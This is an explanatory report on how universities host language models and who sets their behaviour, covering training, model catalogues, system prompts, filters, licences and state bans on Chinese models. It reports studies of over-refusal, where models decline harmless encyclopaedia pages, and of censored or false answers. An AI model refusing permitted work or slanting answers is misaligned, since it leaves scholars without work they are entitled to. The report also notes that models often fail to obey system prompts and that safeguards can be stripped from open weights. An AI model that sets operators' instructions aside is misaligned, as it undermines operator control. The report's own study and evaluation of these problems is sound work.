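# Who sets the rules for model behaviour when universities host their own language models

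## What it means for a university to host a language model

Many universities now offer students and staff a chatbot under the university's own name. Some of these chatbots use a language model that the university runs on its own computers. Others send users' questions to a model that a company such as OpenAI runs and sells access to. In both cases, the university makes only some of the decisions about what the chatbot will discuss or decline and what happens to the questions people type into it.

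A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer (the organisation behind the model) sets during training. Training has roughly two stages. The developer first adjusts the weights until the predictions fit an enormous body of text, and then adjusts them again on examples of wanted and unwanted answers. The second stage makes the model usable for answering questions and produces most of its refusals, the cases in which the model itself declines a request.

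An open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, is one whose weights anyone can download and run after accepting the licence. OpenAI keeps the weights of most of the models behind ChatGPT, and customers send their requests to computers that OpenAI or a cloud partner controls. A university that has a model's weights still may not know what text the developer trained it on, or why it declines certain requests. But the university's copy stays the same until the university replaces it, whatever the developer does later.

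### What a campus needs to run one

A single user can run a language model on a laptop. Utrecht University's *AI tools for students* (2026) lists this among the privacy-friendly options, and adds that the result depends on the processor, the memory and the size of the model. A service for a whole campus requires more. ESIIL, an environmental data lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, says open models "are easier to download than they are to operate", because a shared service also needs logins, monitoring, documentation, cost control and someone responsible for it when it breaks.

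*Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in Delft on 16 March 2026, where Dutch universities compared their experiences of hosting language models. More than 80 engineers, data stewards, teachers, researchers and policy staff from Dutch universities, national infrastructure bodies and European hosting projects attended keynotes, breakout groups and a panel. The paper presents the results as observations from practice, not as statistically representative. This caution is justified, because people who give up a day to discuss hosting mostly host models already or would like to. The paper is therefore good evidence of the problems operators run into, but not of how common those problems are.

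The two Dutch university services run on modest hardware. Nebula, at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, uses two graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic) and has handled a peak of about 35 simultaneous users. TULIP, at Delft University of Technology, has a single machine with three Nvidia L40S cards. Each card has 48 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 144, and a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 of them before it processes any requests. Operators do compress the weights or pick smaller models, but the budget has then narrowed their choice before anyone has considered how the candidate models behave.

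The hardware runs serving software, such as Ollama or vLLM, which loads the model's weights and processes incoming requests. Most people see only a chat page, often provided by the open-source program Open WebUI. *NuPaD* (2026), a framework for AI assistants in subatomic physics teaching, describes how such a page works in a course. One server hosts the page, keeps a searchable index of the course documents and connects to the model. The administrator prepares a preset tied to those documents, and the student selects it from a drop-down menu. For each question, the software finds the relevant paragraphs and supplies them to the model. This setup is attractive because students don't have to configure anything, though it also leaves them with no part in deciding how the assistant is configured.

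The chat page sends the model one long text made up of the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message in every conversation), the conversation so far, any documents and the new question. So whoever runs the chat page can alter the answers without changing the model's weights. Researchers who want to send thousands of requests from a script use an API (access by program) instead, where the system prompt may be absent. Ahmed and colleagues report that the operators of Nebula and of Blablador, a larger service at the Jülich research centre in Germany, build a system prompt into the chat page and leave the API more open.

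### Local, external and hybrid services

The workshop paper sorts campus services into three operating models by who runs them, since a chat page looks much the same whoever runs the service.

A university that hosts a language model locally runs it on its own machines. This gives the university control over data, access and when a model is retired, but it also has to provide the hardware and staff and handle procurement and security. For example, according to RWTH Aachen University's *LLM Hosting*, its IT centre runs several open-weight models on the university's computing cluster, offers them through a web page and an API, and stores no prompts. The service is still in beta and may be unavailable when the cluster is down for maintenance.

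An external gateway passes requests on to a vendor's models. A university can set one up quickly and offer a wide choice of models, which suits experiments and low-risk uses, but it then faces privacy questions, unpredictable bills and dependence on the vendor. The University of Vienna's service is close to this pattern. Under its *u:ai Terms of Use*, the company ACOmarket operates the chatbot, and both the chatbot and the models run on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

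The hybrid, or portfolio, model combines the two and may add machines that several universities share. Nebula has two GPUs, but it is a hybrid because its gateway software gives users one address and one key for both local models and those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. EduGenAI, a Dutch national pilot, is also a hybrid. The University of Twente's *AI in education, research and administration* describes it as offering open-source and commercial models on in-house infrastructure and in the public cloud. Unlike the simpler arrangements, a hybrid service needs a rule about which requests may go where.

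A university's name on a chatbot does not reliably show who hosts the model. Utrecht launched UU AI-Chat in September 2026. Utrecht University's login page, *UU AI Chat*, describes it as "a university-developed AI platform", and the university told the press that having its own AI environment adds to its digital autonomy. Yet Bergshoeff (2026), in *Meer digitale autonomie* ("More digital autonomy"), reported that the chatbot builds on paid versions of ChatGPT, and Utrecht University's *Disclaimer UU AI-Chat* lists OpenAI, Mistral and SURF, the Dutch universities' IT cooperative, among its model suppliers. Bergshoeff also wrote that the chatbot runs on the university's own servers in Europe. Those servers may hold the chat page and the stored conversations, but they can hardly perform the computation behind a ChatGPT answer, because OpenAI does not share the model's weights.

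Utrecht's claim still has substance, because the university developed the environment, decides which models to offer and can switch suppliers. But it cannot inspect the inside of an OpenAI model or keep it running after OpenAI withdraws it. "Own chatbot" can describe this arrangement or one in which the university controls the model itself, and the two differ greatly in who sets the rules.

### Why universities go to the trouble

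Most accounts of hosting put privacy first. Some research data is not allowed to leave the institution. Even where data can leave, Ahmed and colleagues describe privacy officers who have to negotiate a contract, assess the data processing and monitor compliance for each new commercial tool. People use the commercial tools anyway. One institution at the workshop counted around 3.5 million API calls a month from its network to commercial providers.

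Reproducible research is another reason to host a model, and perhaps the one most particular to universities. If a company changes or withdraws a model in the middle of a project, the researchers may have to repeat their experiments. Ryan Daniels of Cambridge made this argument in a February 2026 talk, *Scaling LLMs to serve the academic community*, urging researchers to stop treating AI as a tool they rent and to treat it as "infrastructure we control". That control includes the model's behaviour. The workshop participants listed control over "models and guardrails" among their motives, alongside public money, intellectual property and export controls. It seems that most universities wanted to keep their data in-house and took on rules for a model's behaviour only as a consequence.

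The cost argument for hosting a model is weaker than its supporters suppose. Commercial providers charge by the amount of text, so heavy use gets expensive, and they can change the price. But a GPU costs money even when idle, and participants in a later discussion pointed out that at Dutch electricity prices, a service with light or intermittent use may cost more than buying access. Staff add to the expense. Blablador began as more or less one person's work and now has a staff of four, with more to come. The university also doesn't get the strongest models, though some at the workshop thought being "six months behind" was acceptable for many academic purposes.

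inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reported on 23 November that California's public college and university systems are considering in-house alternatives to ChatGPT. Only the community colleges have given a cost. The California Community Colleges' *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request* asks the state for $9 million once and $12 million a year ($21 million in the first year) for a partnership with UC San Diego, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) and CENIC, the organisation that runs the network connecting California's campuses. The money would buy hardware for running models and make it available to all 116 colleges. The hardware would join CENIC AIR, a shared pool that had 1,044 GPUs and equipment at more than 20 campuses in March 2026 (SDSC, 2026).

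The colleges give privacy as one reason and promise the work "at a fraction of the cost of commercial solutions". The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month, and at that price $12 million a year pays for 100,000 people. By this rough comparison, the shared hardware has to serve many more people than that, with models good enough that students do not return to ChatGPT. It may well do so, but the colleges' request includes no calculation to show it.

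Of the other two systems, the University of California has made no formal proposal, and California State University speaks of "initial conversations". All three systems still buy AI services from vendors. In the same month, the University of California announced a new agreement with OpenAI before the purchase terms were final. UC San Diego, one of its campuses, already runs open-weight models on its own GPU cluster behind a gateway. Its head of IT services explained in Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026) that the aim is to depend less on any single vendor. If the colleges get their money, a college in the far north of the state will use machines that people in San Diego help to run, and the statement that "the university sets the rules" will need clarifying there too.

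### Where a rule can enter

The University of Amsterdam has been unusually frank about the limits of its own position. In the University of Amsterdam's *UvA AI Chat*, it concedes that it does not control how the underlying model learns, and claims control over filtering, permitted questions and the system prompt. A fuller list has six entries:

1. Training and licence. The developer sets the weights and the conditions on which others may use them.
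2. Choice of model. The operator, usually a computing centre, decides which models are on offer and which one comes up by default.
3. System prompt. The operator writes standing instructions, and a teacher or user may be able to add to them or replace them.
4. Filter. A separate program checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks some of them.
5. Usage terms. The university tells users in writing what they may do with the service.
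6. Records. The operator, and any vendor behind it, decides what to keep of each conversation.

The formula for the model helps distinguish these controls. An answer depends on the model's weights, the text it receives and some chance. The developer's training and the operator's choice of model determine the weights, and the system prompt changes the text. A filter intercepts what goes in or comes out without changing the weights or the text. Usage terms and records affect how people use the model but don't change the model itself.

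### One request, six decisions

Suppose a historian of the Rwandan genocide pastes a translated RTLM transcript into a campus chatbot and asks how the broadcast prepares its audience for violence. RTLM was the radio station that in 1994 called Tutsi cockroaches and incited listeners to kill them. The request is ordinary scholarship, but the transcript contains slurs and calls for murder.

The developer sets the model's initial behaviour through training. If the developer trained the model to decline anything that resembles incitement, the historian may get a refusal, or a few paragraphs on the evils of hate speech instead of an analysis. The university could change this behaviour by training an open-weight model further, but a small computing centre may not have the money or skill to do so. The licence matters less here, unless its prohibitions are broad enough to cover the study of propaganda.

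The easier remedy is to use a different model, but the operator decides which models are available. Ahmed and colleagues mention cost, provenance, licence terms, jurisdiction, bias and fit with the institution's values as grounds for excluding a model. The historian can try another model if several are offered, as at Utrecht, but otherwise has to accept the operator's choice.

The system prompt can also affect the historian's analysis. An instruction to avoid offensive topics would do little harm on a page for prospective students but could spoil the analysis, unless the prompt also explained that users work with historical sources. The University of Amsterdam keeps its system prompt more minimal than those of many commercial services so that limits with a commercial purpose do not hamper academic work. It also lets users write their own standing instructions, called "Personas", which the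 historian can use to repair some of the damage without asking anyone.

The historian cannot adjust the filter, and Amsterdam's published settings show that small details of it can decide the outcome. The university has turned off its hate filter for user input so that users can paste in sources containing slurs for analysis, but it has set the same filter to its strictest level for the model's output. The hate filter therefore lets the transcript through but may block an answer that quotes the broadcast. The violence filter is at its strictest level in both directions. It allows historical discussion without violent instructions and blocks violent or instructive content, "even mild". A broadcast that tells people to kill their neighbours is both a historical source and a violent instruction. On a plain reading of the settings, the violence filter could block the source that the university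 turned off the hate filter to admit, though only a test would show whether it does. The people who set the thresholds could change that, but the historian could only paraphrase the broadcast, which would defeat the purpose of studying its rhetoric.

Usage terms probably wouldn't prohibit this request. Utrecht's disclaimer forbids, among other things, using its chatbot to grade student work, assess job applicants or predict people's behaviour, but nothing on the list covers the study of propaganda. If the historian adds interviews that reveal living survivors' health or political opinions, Utrecht University bars that data unless the user has the right privacy documentation. Whoever approves that documentation then decides whether the interviews can be used.

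Record-keeping does not change the model's answer, but it may affect whether the historian wants to ask. At Aachen the operator keeps no prompts. At GWDG, the computing centre that runs the Chat AI service in Göttingen, storage depends on the model the historian picks. The centre stores no requests to the models it hosts itself, according to GWDG's *Data Privacy Notice*. For external models, Microsoft reserves the right to keep messages for up to 30 days to prevent abuse, according to GWDG's *Chat AI FAQ*. The centre sends Microsoft the transcript without user information, but a check for abuse might still flag a page of incitement to genocide.

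## Choosing the model: what the developer has already decided

A computing centre that adds a model to its catalogue also takes on the developer's decisions about which requests the model declines, how it words its answers and how cautious it is about politics. Few centres can afford to retrain a model, so most influence trained behaviour mainly through their choice of model.

### How training produces a refusal

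Most refusals come from the second stage of training, which usually begins with sample conversations in which an assistant answers most requests and declines some. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and a human rater or a second model ranks them against the developer's guidelines. The training software adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. If the raters keep preferring refusals when a request mentions explosives, the model becomes likely to refuse such requests and others that resemble them.

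The result is a set of tendencies rather than a list of banned topics that an operator could edit. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues show how gradual the boundary between answering and refusing can be. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to repeat certain Wikipedia articles, making 100 requests for each. It refused "History of abortion" every time, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and "Skilled worker" never. A user whose request is refused near this boundary may get an answer by sending the same request again.

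Models can also show political caution in ways that counting refusals doesn't measure. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models declined to give opinions on permissive and repressive governments at similar rates. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that people should not protest against the repressive ones.

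Some of a model's political leanings come from the first stage of training. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* that looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and other American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%, so a university cannot completely avoid Chinese propaganda by choosing a non-Chinese model.

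### What a safety score measures

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, compared commercially available models using a tool made by Contreras's own company, Aymara. Contreras wrote ten policies, on subjects such as hate speech, self-harm and professional advice, and the tool generated 25 provocative requests for each. An AI judge marked every answer safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 requests that the judge scored inconsistently. A human rater checked a sample of the remaining answers and agreed with the judge on 93% of the sample.

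Mean scores ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. The seven lowest-scoring models, including Meta's Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-R1, all have downloadable weights. This is weak evidence against campus hosting, because no two models differed significantly after a correction for the number of comparisons. Scores varied much more by subject than by model, averaging 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

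A university should also ask what counts as safe. Contreras gave the tool an example of a good test of the hate speech policy, a request to explain common national stereotypes "from a historical perspective". A model that complied would probably fail the test, yet a lecturer on the history of prejudice might well want the answer. The model at the top of such a ranking could be less useful to the historian with the RTLM transcript than one in the middle.

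Dai and colleagues measured the opposite fault, refusing harmless material. Every two weeks, their monitoring system, AI Watchman, asks each model to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek's overall rate was in between, at 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but it refused 30.9% of the pages on 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, against 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

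Repeating an encyclopaedia article is an unusual task, and length was a stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals. The refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would refuse a student's request. The differences between topics are more informative because every model received the same pages.

AI Watchman also recorded unannounced changes. During two weeks in August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose to 60%. A university's own copy of a model would not change in this way, but it would also keep any faults it had when the university installed it.

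### What is left of Chinese censorship on a campus server

The 30.9% figure does not directly apply to a university that hosts DeepSeek itself. Dai and colleagues used the company's own API, and many of the refusals were an error message reading "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter outside the model. The downloaded weights would not include that filter.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) shows how much such a filter can block. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.6, refused 20 questions about company reports when they came through its own API, but answered all 20 when they reached its systems through an intermediary. Eight of the questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Both routes led to Moonshot's systems,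 so the experiment separates the filter's effect from the model's but does not show how a local copy would behave.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested a situation closer to that of a university hosting its own model. They put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to eight systems, including DeepSeek-R1 on the company's own service and a copy of it on Amazon's cloud, and measured how much each system's answers differed from the others'. DeepSeek's own service deviated significantly, but the copy on Amazon's cloud did not. This is encouraging for self-hosting, but the test measures overall difference from other models, so it could miss a few refusals or evasions.

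There is good evidence that some of the developer's decisions about behaviour remain when a university hosts the model itself. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study by Naseh and colleagues found censorship-like behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 across languages, and also in smaller models trained on its answers, which points to training as a cause. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal workings of models and identifies a feature (a recurring pattern in a model's computations) for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Because this feature is part of the model, a university that downloads either one gets it too.

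Newer versions of a model are not necessarily less restricted. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle political claims, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those critical of China. For ten of the 19 models, compliance fell by less than ten points. The benchmark counts refusals by a model separately from blocks imposed by Moonshot's API.

Refusals are also easier to notice than false answers, which may not prompt a student to look elsewhere. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while the models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One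 Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu connect the pattern to China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which require models to uphold "core socialist values" and make companies responsible for screening out prohibited content. Their study is observational, so it cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals, but the explanation is plausible because the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive questions. If they are right, a regulator in Beijing helped shape the Chinese models that a computing centre in California or Lower Saxony downloads.

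People who hold a model's weights can generally remove its built-in safeguards, but removing refusals does not necessarily remove a slant in its answers. In *Guided Intelligence*, a report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including models that others had built on Chinese ones. They found official Chinese guidance in the models of all ten, and supposedly uncensored versions of DeepSeek still gave answers that reflected it.

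A result from July 2026 seems to contradict Naseh and colleagues. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company CTGT had trained a smaller model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not inherit the censorship. One possible explanation is that CTGT built its model for financial work, so the training material may have passed on little of DeepSeek's political behaviour. However, CTGT tested only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship failed to transfer.

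A university that hosts a Chinese model will probably lose the vendor's filter but keep some of the trained behaviour. How much of that behaviour remains depends on the version, and a short test on the university's own copy would be a better guide than any of the published percentages.

### The language of the question

Such a test should cover the languages that people on campus use. In *Building UniGPT*, a 2024 presentation of the University of Münster's service, Radas noted that initial experiments showed "less safety in German than English", but gave no figures. The presentation lists this as an organisational challenge, along with the risk that people will criticise the university for the model's toxic answers.

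Later tests confirm that the language of a prompt affects how models behave, though the direction varies. Pan and Xu found that every model they tested refused more often in Chinese than in English. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, found that the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. Colville and colleagues found that several Chinese models were easier to trick into giving dangerous information in English than in Chinese.

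The difference between languages may appear as deflection, such as pointing the user to official channels, rather than refusal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese were deflections, compared with 2% in English. On a campus, this affects sinologists and Chinese students most, because they have the best reasons to ask in Chinese.

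These findings leave the question open for German, which was not among NIST's four languages, and Contreras tested only in English. A German computing centre that relies on an English safety score is assuming that the score also holds in German, which Münster's experiments called into doubt.

### Bans that follow the model onto campus

Several North American governments and universities have restricted Chinese models, mostly for security reasons. The strongest reason is that the vendor's app sends what people type to the company. Model weights on a campus server do not do this by themselves. The University of British Columbia makes this distinction, blocking DeepSeek's apps and website but permitting the downloaded model (UBC, 2025). Virginia's executive order also applies to the website and the app, according to Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to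 DeepSeek* (2025).

Other rules restrict models by where they were developed. The University of Florida's *UFIT Research Computing Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits the use, on any university computer, of language models developed by organisations in China, Russia or five other listed countries. The policy mentions no exception for research, so as written it would prevent a political scientist in Florida from studying censorship in the Chinese model Qwen on the university's supercomputer. According to The Center Square, Louisiana bars its public universities from using AI that hostile foreign governments develop or operate, and names DeepSeek as an example.

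Texas universities have read the state's list of prohibited technologies differently. The state added DeepSeek in January 2025 without saying whether this covered the open model. McLarty (2025), in *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance*, told the institutions of the Texas A&M System to presume that it did and to keep the model off their machines. UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* lists "DeepSeek (app)".

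The question became more important in January 2026, when the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* added Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. McLarty reads the list as now ruling out Qwen as well. The Texas A&M System's *Prohibited Technology* (2026) applies the rules to employees and to anyone using its members' networks. The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's separate list, *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers*, bars institutions from contracting for education software from developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It is less clear whether downloading free weights counts as such a contract.

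Research funding can subject a university to a ban even when its state has none. In *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, Ewart and Nomura (2025) told University of Idaho employees that the US Department of Energy prohibits DeepSeek's downloadable weights on equipment bought with department money or connected to department networks. The university went further and told everyone to delete their copies, with limited exceptions. New York's state university system, SUNY, told its state-operated campuses to prohibit downloads on the systems they manage, though it described the aim as aligning "non-research uses" with state policy. The Buffalo campus notice, *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* (Zamer, 2026), addresses faculty, staff and students.

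Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) described the federal government weighing restrictions after Moonshot released Kimi K3. An American university that builds courses or research on a Chinese model therefore risks losing the model in the middle of a project, a risk that self-hosting was supposed to remove.

### What the licences forbid

The licence binds the university, which accepts it by downloading the weights, but has no effect on the model's answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits use, modification and redistribution for any purpose, provided that existing notices stay in place. OpenAI adds a short policy requiring users to obey the law. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models also use Apache 2.0, although some earlier Qwen models had more restrictive terms.

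Up to Gemma 3, Google's terms for its Gemma models prohibited a list of uses and required anyone offering a model as a hosted service to include those prohibitions in an enforceable agreement with users. A university offering Gemma 3 therefore had to write some of Google's rules into its own usage terms. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a computing centre that upgrades no longer has to do this.

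Meta still uses its own licence for Llama, with an acceptable use policy that prohibits uses including violence, weapons, deception and the unlicensed practice of professions. The university promises not to use the model in these ways or let others do so. Students who use the chat page have made no promise to Meta, so the policy applies to them only through the university's rules. Meta cannot see what happens on a campus server, so it is unlikely to enforce the policy unless somebody complains.

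A less conspicuous clause may matter more for European universities. Starting with Llama 3.2, Meta withheld the rights to its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from individuals living in the EU and companies based there. People who only use a service containing such a model are exempt. Whether a public university is a "company" in Meta's sense is a question for lawyers. Radas's presentation names Llama 3.2 90B, a multimodal model, as one of Münster's next steps, but it lists each model's licence only by type, such as "Apache" or "Own License", which doesn't show the restriction.

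### Two catalogues

The University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) offers three main models to staff and faculty, with some student use. It recommends Gemma 4 26B for general chat and writing, Qwen 3.8 27B for science, research, long documents and code, and gpt-oss-120b for complex reasoning. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

This advice compares the models by ability but not by trained behaviour, which could mislead some users. A historian with a long document on the Tiananmen protests who followed it would choose Qwen, which may handle the length best but belongs to the group of models with the worst record on that subject. The selection guide could warn users about this in one sentence.

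UCSB acknowledges that built-in safety is "imperfect in both directions". It tells users whose requests are refused without good reason to rephrase them and, if that fails, to write to the help desk. Trying one of the other two models would often be quicker, since models from three developers are unlikely to refuse exactly the same requests. Users can also ask for a new model, and the operator tries to keep the selection stable within each academic quarter.

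Purdue University offers a far wider choice of models. *Providing On-Prem GenAI Inference Services to a Campus Community*, by Rodenbeck, Gough and colleagues, describes two services that opened in autumn 2024, one for Purdue and one for users of the national supercomputer Anvil. By July 2025, the two had more than 1,000 users in total, and each offered about 15 models. The hardware for both cost around $100,000.

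Purdue makes this practical by compressing each weight to four bits, which allow only 16 different values. A model with 70 billion parameters then takes up about 35 gigabytes, a quarter of its uncompressed size. The team chose the serving program Ollama because it is better than vLLM at switching between many models, although vLLM processed text four to five times as fast in their tests.

Rounding the weights changes the model slightly, and the developer's safety tests may not have covered the compressed version. Rodenbeck and colleagues report response times for their set-up but no comparison of refusals before and after compression. The effect may be small, but here the operator does alter the model's trained behaviour, perhaps without intending to.

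Purdue makes smaller models the default, yet the 70-billion-parameter models account for 35 to 40% of use, so many users evidently switch when they want better answers. Those who never open the menu get the trained behaviour of whichever model the operator made the default. The smallest model on offer, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, was trained on R1's answers, and Naseh and colleagues found inherited censorship in small models of this kind.

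### Apertus and its charter

With Apertus, universities made the developer's decisions themselves. The two Swiss federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, trained the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights under Apache 2.0, together with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Outsiders can therefore investigate where a behaviour came from, which is impossible with Llama or Qwen.

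The developers wrote the Swiss AI Charter for politically and morally contested questions. Its principles include respectful communication, preventing harm and handling conflicts between values, and draw on Swiss traditions of neutrality, consensus and multilingualism. During the last stage of training, another language model scored candidate answers to contested questions by how well they fitted the charter, and the training favoured answers with higher scores. For ordinary questions, the developers used a more conventional measure of answer quality.

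The team also surveyed a small group of Swiss residents, who largely agreed with the principles. Most developers cannot show this much consultation, but the survey tested only whether people liked the charter. Most people will endorse respect and preventing harm in the abstract. They are more likely to disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration or euthanasia is neutral, and a survey about principles cannot resolve those disagreements.

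A Dutch or American university that hosts Apertus still inherits decisions made by Swiss academics. But its staff can read the charter, dispute it and, in principle, retrain the model on their own version.

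## The system prompt: who writes it and how far it reaches

A university that cannot afford to retrain a model can still give it written instructions in a system prompt. System prompts cost almost nothing to change, take effect with the next message and require no knowledge of machine learning, so computing centres, teachers and students all write them. But models do not always follow these prompts. At the University of Münster, more than 99% of requests also bypass the chat page, where an operator would normally set the prompt.

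### How the prompt reaches the model

When a user sends a question, the chat page assembles a list of messages and labels each with a role: "system" for the system prompt, "user" for the user's questions and "assistant" for the model's earlier answers. The serving software then turns the list into one continuous text using a chat template, which the developer distributes with the weights. The template puts special markers around each message. The model retains nothing between messages, so the chat page sends the system prompt again with every question.

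Some templates have no place for a system prompt. Open WebUI's *Chat Parameters*, part of the documentation for the chat page that many campuses use, warns that with certain models the server rejects anything except alternating user and assistant messages. Google's Gemma 3 avoids the error by putting the system text at the start of the user's first message. The model then has no marker separating the operator's words from the user's.

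Where the markers exist, the model has to learn what they mean. During the second stage of training, the developer includes conversations in which the system prompt conflicts with the user's request. For example, the system prompt might restrict the assistant to cooking while the user asks for tax advice. Training favours answers that respect the system prompt. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described a version of this method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024).

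As a result, the model tends to favour text between the system markers. The serving software does not check the finished answer against the system prompt or block an answer that violates it. The model processes the operator's instructions and the user's message together, and a long or insistent message can outweigh the instructions. Open WebUI can reliably stop a student from editing an administrator's prompt through ordinary access rights, but it has no comparable way to make the model obey that prompt.

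### How often models obey

Researchers usually test this preference by creating conflicts between instructions. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks, in which instructions of different rank either agree or conflict. All the models tested did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly.

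*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler conflicts, such as a system prompt that requires one language and a user message that requires another. None of the six models, which included open-weight and commercial ones, consistently followed the system prompt over the user message. They tended to follow certain kinds of instruction whichever message contained them. Presenting an instruction as the wish of an authority or an expert influenced the models more than giving it the system role, which is a problem for an operator who relies on the role alone.

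Most conversations contain no conflicting instructions, so these figures do not mean that a campus chatbot ignores its system prompt half the time. A model that fails these tests may still keep consistently to a requested tone or format. Both studies also used models that are now old. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, on conflicts of this kind, but reports in their model card that they generally handled them worse than its closed model o4-mini. An operator can reasonably use a system prompt to set a default, but should not rely on it to prevent something that a determined user wants.

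### Prompts from the computing centre

The operator's prompt affects everyone who uses the chat page. Ahmed and colleagues link the built-in prompts of Blablador and Nebula to users' inexperience, since many people do not know how to write a good system prompt or set technical options such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into an answer. Both services give API users more freedom because those users' expertise varies more.

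This is sensible if the prompt exists to make the chatbot easier to use. If the operator also means it to prevent misuse, the arrangement exempts the people best able to misuse the model. The workshop participants mentioned a milder alternative, a library of prompt templates that users can copy, such as Maastricht University's. Users can then decide whether to use a template, but the library only helps those who look for it.

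*RWTHgpt latest developments* (Decker, 2024) describes a gateway at RWTH Aachen that allowed a separate system prompt, budget and usage limit for each role, group or project. The gateway gave access to models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which are separate from the open-weight models that Aachen hosts itself. It opened to about 10,000 employees in July 2024, and by October the lessons learned included "Optimize the system-prompt".

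A prompt for each project is useful because people who edit medieval charters need different help from people who answer the IT hotline. But a prompt for each role means that a professor and a secretary could ask the same model the same question and get different answers because of their jobs, and neither could easily find out why. Decker's slides show that the gateway could assign prompts this way, but not what the prompts contained or how much they differed.

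### Prompts from teachers and research groups

Teachers usually write their instructions into what Open WebUI calls a custom model. Open WebUI's *Models* describes this as a wrapper around a base model that adds a system prompt and, optionally, documents and tools. The name is misleading because the base model's weights do not change. The author can share the custom model with particular people or groups, who then see it in the same menu as the ordinary models.

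TU Wien's *Assistants & Prompts* suggests building a course assistant that has the lecture notes, or a reviewer for grant proposals. *KI.Toolbox Chatbot*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), shows staff the same steps for building an assistant, with GPT-5-mini as an example of a base model. Purdue RCAC's *Workspace* says that a custom model's prompt applies through the API as well as on the chat page.

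A teacher's prompt may outlast the model it was written for. TU Wien usually replaces its models every few months, and whoever built an assistant then has to choose a new base model for it. Open WebUI also has an optional setting that automatically switches an assistant to the default model when its base model is unavailable. This keeps the assistant available to the class, but halfway through the term it may start to follow the same instructions more loosely or refuse different requests. The teacher would need to test it again, but may not know that the model has changed if the switch was automatic.

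### Prompts from users

Chat AI, the Göttingen service that many German universities share, gives the user the most control. GWDG's *Chat AI* recommends setting a system prompt before starting a session, and University of Duisburg-Essen's *Chat AI* repeats the advice to its own members. In one of GWDG's examples, the model plays a difficult interviewer at the German railway company and the user plays an applicant for a conductor's job. Another asks for detailed answers about data science with citations to at least three research papers. That example is risky because a model without a search tool may invent the papers it cites.

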